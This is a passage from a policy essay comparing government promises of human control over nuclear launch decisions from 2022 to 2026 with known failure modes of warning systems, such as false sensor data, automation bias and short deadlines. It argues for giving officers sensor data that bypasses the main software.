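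Surveys avoid some of these problems, though they measure public opinion rather than what officials do. On the website Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young report that neither calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" nor first asking about science fiction films significantly changed the overall attitudes of 1,000 Americans. Only people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but their taste in films may not be the cause.

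Archives could provide better evidence of how officials responded. If Latham was already circulating a draft of NSDD-145 before June 1983, the film had less influence than its admirers claim. If the Pentagon moved programmers or money from missile warning to computer security after Reagan's question, the film did more harm than anyone has yet shown.

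## What promises of human control cover and leave out

Seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons have promised in some form that people will stay in control of them. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. These promises are better evidence of what officials prepared for than officials' reactions to films. A government that feared only a machine launching missiles would need one promise, but it would need several more if it also feared bad data, faulty programs or a president with seven minutes to think.

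### Four texts and their wording

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration promised that a person would take part in every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Because "informing" the president happens before the launch decision, the promise covers part of the warning process as well as the order to fire. It doesn't mention AI, so it applies as much to the warning computers of the 1970s as to a neural network.

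The promise comes at the end of a lesser-known paragraph about mistaken and accidental launches. The department wrote there that redundant sensors gave it high confidence that it would detect and identify an attack, and that the president would have time for full deliberation in "the most plausible scenarios". The United States could still launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so. The department also said it would commission an independent review of the weapons, the command system and the warning systems, as Congress had ordered. Elsewhere in the document, it set out plans for better protection against hackers and for "advanced decision support technology".

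The Union of Concerned Scientists disputes the claim about time. In *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, it welcomes the statement that American forces could withstand a first attack, but objects that the president could still have only ten minutes to decide. Both may be right, since the department was describing the most plausible scenarios while its critics were describing the most dangerous one. The department declined to take missiles off alert, arguing that doing so could tempt an enemy to attack.

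On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers the decision but not the information used to make it, and ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* calls the agreement only a starting point.

The Biden-Xi wording is ambiguous even about automatic launch. A president who adopted Lowther and McGiffin's system could claim to have kept control of the decision by approving the responses in advance. The 2022 American promise rules this out more clearly, because it also requires people to take part in informing the president and carrying out the order. By most accounts, officers in a bunker made the final choice in Perimeter, so that system would satisfy the Biden-Xi wording.

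In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence policy law, the U.S. Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It named how the weapons function, how messages from commanders are verified, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This wording covers executing the president's decisions but not informing them, so the requirement for human action applies only after the president has decided.

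That seems deliberate. In the same section, Congress wrote that AI could make early-warning networks more secure. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning but leaves the final authorisation to humans. The section sets no tests or penalties.

The broadest text has the least support from nuclear-armed states. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

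In the preamble, the Assembly listed other worries, including malfunctions, intruders, misleading outputs and less time to respond. The paragraphs that ask states to act mention none of these. The preamble also refers to automation bias, but as a flaw affecting training data and algorithm design. In a warning centre, the more immediate danger is that an officer will trust what the screen shows when it is wrong.

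The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists France among the opponents at the committee stage, although the resolution cites a French and British promise nearly identical to the American one.

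A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government wants machines to launch missiles. Governments may have objected to the UN supervising their arsenals, or to a text that calls disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war. A broader companion resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, so many governments that did not support the nuclear text accepted the broader one. The United States voted against both. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the Arms Control Association quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime", but the delegation was objecting to the companion resolution.

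### What governments kept, replaced and proposed in 2026

In May 2026, five months after voting against the resolution, the United States repeated its promise in a report to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. The previous administration's promise had also included the word "informing".

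Russia told the same conference that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. That claim is hard to test because a person can play a decisive role in a system that is mostly automatic. Russia had earlier opposed using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. The conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so it produced no joint commitment.

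On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) to speed up military AI. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it rescinded and replaced a Biden memorandum and its accompanying guidance. The new memorandum does not show that the administration had abandoned its nuclear promise, which it had repeated only weeks before. But *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that the memorandum also required the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons, which could change how much human judgment the military requires.

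The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer rule in a draft defence bill, approved on 10 June, that would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). That wording probably avoids Puwal's objection that an earlier bill might outlaw existing multiple-warhead missiles.

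The committee also wanted operators to be able to supervise military AI and shut it down, and testers to try the systems in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. A central record would collect failures and near misses. But the draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, whereas a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to do so. The testing would fall to DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

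None of this was law by mid-November. Senator Tim Kaine told Defense Daily that the bill was moving together with a dispute over defence spending, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain after elections that will give Democrats control of Congress. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which were not about nuclear launch, ended on 21 November with a pledge to keep talking for up to two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

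### The promises beside the record

The table compares these texts with six ways that nuclear systems have gone wrong or could. A "concern" is a danger that the drafters named without asking for any specific action.

| Failure mode | US review, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 | US law, fiscal 2025 | UN resolution, 2025 | Senate draft, 2026 (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor data | Assurance about redundant sensors; independent review | Nothing | Nothing | General concern about distorted information | Nothing specific |
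| Faulty software | The same independent review | Nothing | General principle | Concern | Testing; record of near misses |
| Misplaced trust | A person must take part in informing the president | Nothing | Nothing | Concern about training data and design | Human supervision; study of lost skills |
| Short deadlines | Assurance that time is usually sufficient | Nothing | Nothing | Concern | Nothing |
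| Intrusion | Plan for better protection | Nothing | General principle | Concern | Testing against an adaptive enemy |
| Automatic retaliation | Promise | Promise about the decision | Principle about carrying out orders | Demand | Ban |

Only automatic retaliation appears in every column, and it gets the firmest language. Misplaced trust and short deadlines, which matter most once a false warning reaches a person, get little more than assurances and expressions of concern. To this extent Keating and Singer are right. The public promises mainly forbid the step that begins *Colossus* and *Terminator 2*, handing the launch decision to a computer.

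But the table doesn't show that officials overlooked the other dangers. The Pentagon's 2022 review touches on all six, and the UN drafters named most of them. Governments mostly leave the earlier errors to engineers and internal rules, and Congress took the same approach in its defence law for fiscal 2026. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), that law contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, some of which tell the Pentagon to develop its own standards and frameworks. The provisions cover military AI in general, so they don't establish what tests a nuclear warning program must pass.

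This division can be explained without reference to films. A government can promise not to build an automatic launch system, because building one is a deliberate act. It can't promise that a chip will never fail or that an officer will never believe a false display. It can only make those errors rarer through testing, spare equipment and training, which are hard to cover in one sentence of a summit statement.

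None of these texts cites a film, and their known influences are more ordinary. Encode lobbied for the 2025 provision. Liang traces the 2026 bills to unease about the Pentagon's new AI policies and its dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The headline of Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) sounds like science fiction but gives the same cause.

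### Why a simple ban is still worth having

Singer called such measures "purely symbolic", but both Perimeter and the proposal by Lowther and McGiffin show that specialists have seriously considered automatic launch. A ban on it addresses the removal of people from the launch decision, the only failure that would leave nobody to notice the others.

The promise is also easy to understand. Legislators and foreign governments can compare the American wording of 2022 and 2026 and see that it is still there. They couldn't do this with a software testing manual, even if the Pentagon published one.

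It is hard to check whether a government keeps a promise of human control, because a missile looks the same from a satellite whether a person or a computer orders the launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, recommends that states manage the risks through limits they set for themselves. A ban would still expose a government that wanted to frighten its enemies with automatic retaliation, since it would have to announce the system and so break its promise in public, but a secret system like Perimeter would escape notice.

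Some of the table's empty cells may also reflect rules that exist but are classified. Congress received a classified version of the nuclear review in March 2022, seven months before the public version came out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. The government would have an obvious reason to classify detailed rules for testing warning software, because they could show an enemy how to fool it. So the lack of a public rule is weak evidence that no rule exists.

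Assuming that the secret rules are good would still be unwise, since NORAD had no separate test computer until after its false alarms. Secrecy also means that one country can't be reassured by another's testing.

### A person with nothing to check against

The Arms Control Association calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient". A president who must decide within minutes, using information that software has filtered, may do little more than approve the software's conclusion. The West Point cadets resisted bad advice fairly well, but they could look at the aircraft for themselves.

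Being "in the loop" is poorly defined. The Pentagon's 2012 definition requires a person to select and authorise specific targets. This makes sense for a drone or a gun, but it leaves unclear what a person must do when judging whether a missile warning is real. The nuclear states have not agreed on a definition of their own, and according to the association, the major ones are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

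Two different warning centres could therefore satisfy the American promise. In one, an officer sees a single assessment that software has assembled from every sensor, and presses a button to confirm it. In the other, the officer also sees satellite and radar data that has not passed through that software. In November 1979, direct data of this kind showed that an attack warning was false, but an officer in the first centre would have had no data to contradict the warning.

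The earlier figures for false alerts show how much this could matter:

mistaken approvals = false alerts × chance that the person approves one.

In this invented example, two independent sensors produce ten false alerts in 1,000 years. An officer who wrongly approves one in ten would approve one of them, and an officer who wrongly approves nine in ten would approve nine. If the sensors share a faulty processor, they produce 2,010 false alerts, and even the more careful officer would approve 201. That is far worse than the ten that would go through with independent sensors and no officer. The example assumes that the officer judges equally well in both cases, and real officers did much better in 1979 and 1980. Still, it shows that a promise about the person gives little protection without some assurance about the equipment.

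Software could still have a place in the president's briefing. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that people should compare AI support with the procedures it would replace, not with an ideal. On Blair's timeline, the briefing now lasts about a minute, so a well-tested program might improve on it. The essay concedes, however, that the machine could end up making the decision in practice while a person keeps it formally. The 2022 wording can't prevent that, because an officer who approves every assessment still takes part in "informing" the president.

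Some campaigners want a broader promise. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a declaration in which they ask nuclear-armed states to allow more time to check whether information is reliable, and to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear weapons. The extra time would help with nearly every row of the table. Requiring a second person would be a change in the United States, where the president can decide alone. It might restrain a reckless leader, but two people who hear the same briefing can both believe a false warning.

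Governments could more usefully promise that the officers who confirm a warning will always have some sensor data that bypasses the main software. The UN resolution already asks governments to publish policies that put human control into practice, and a government could include this promise in its policy without revealing how its sensors work. The promise would cover the kind of error that put false missiles on American screens.
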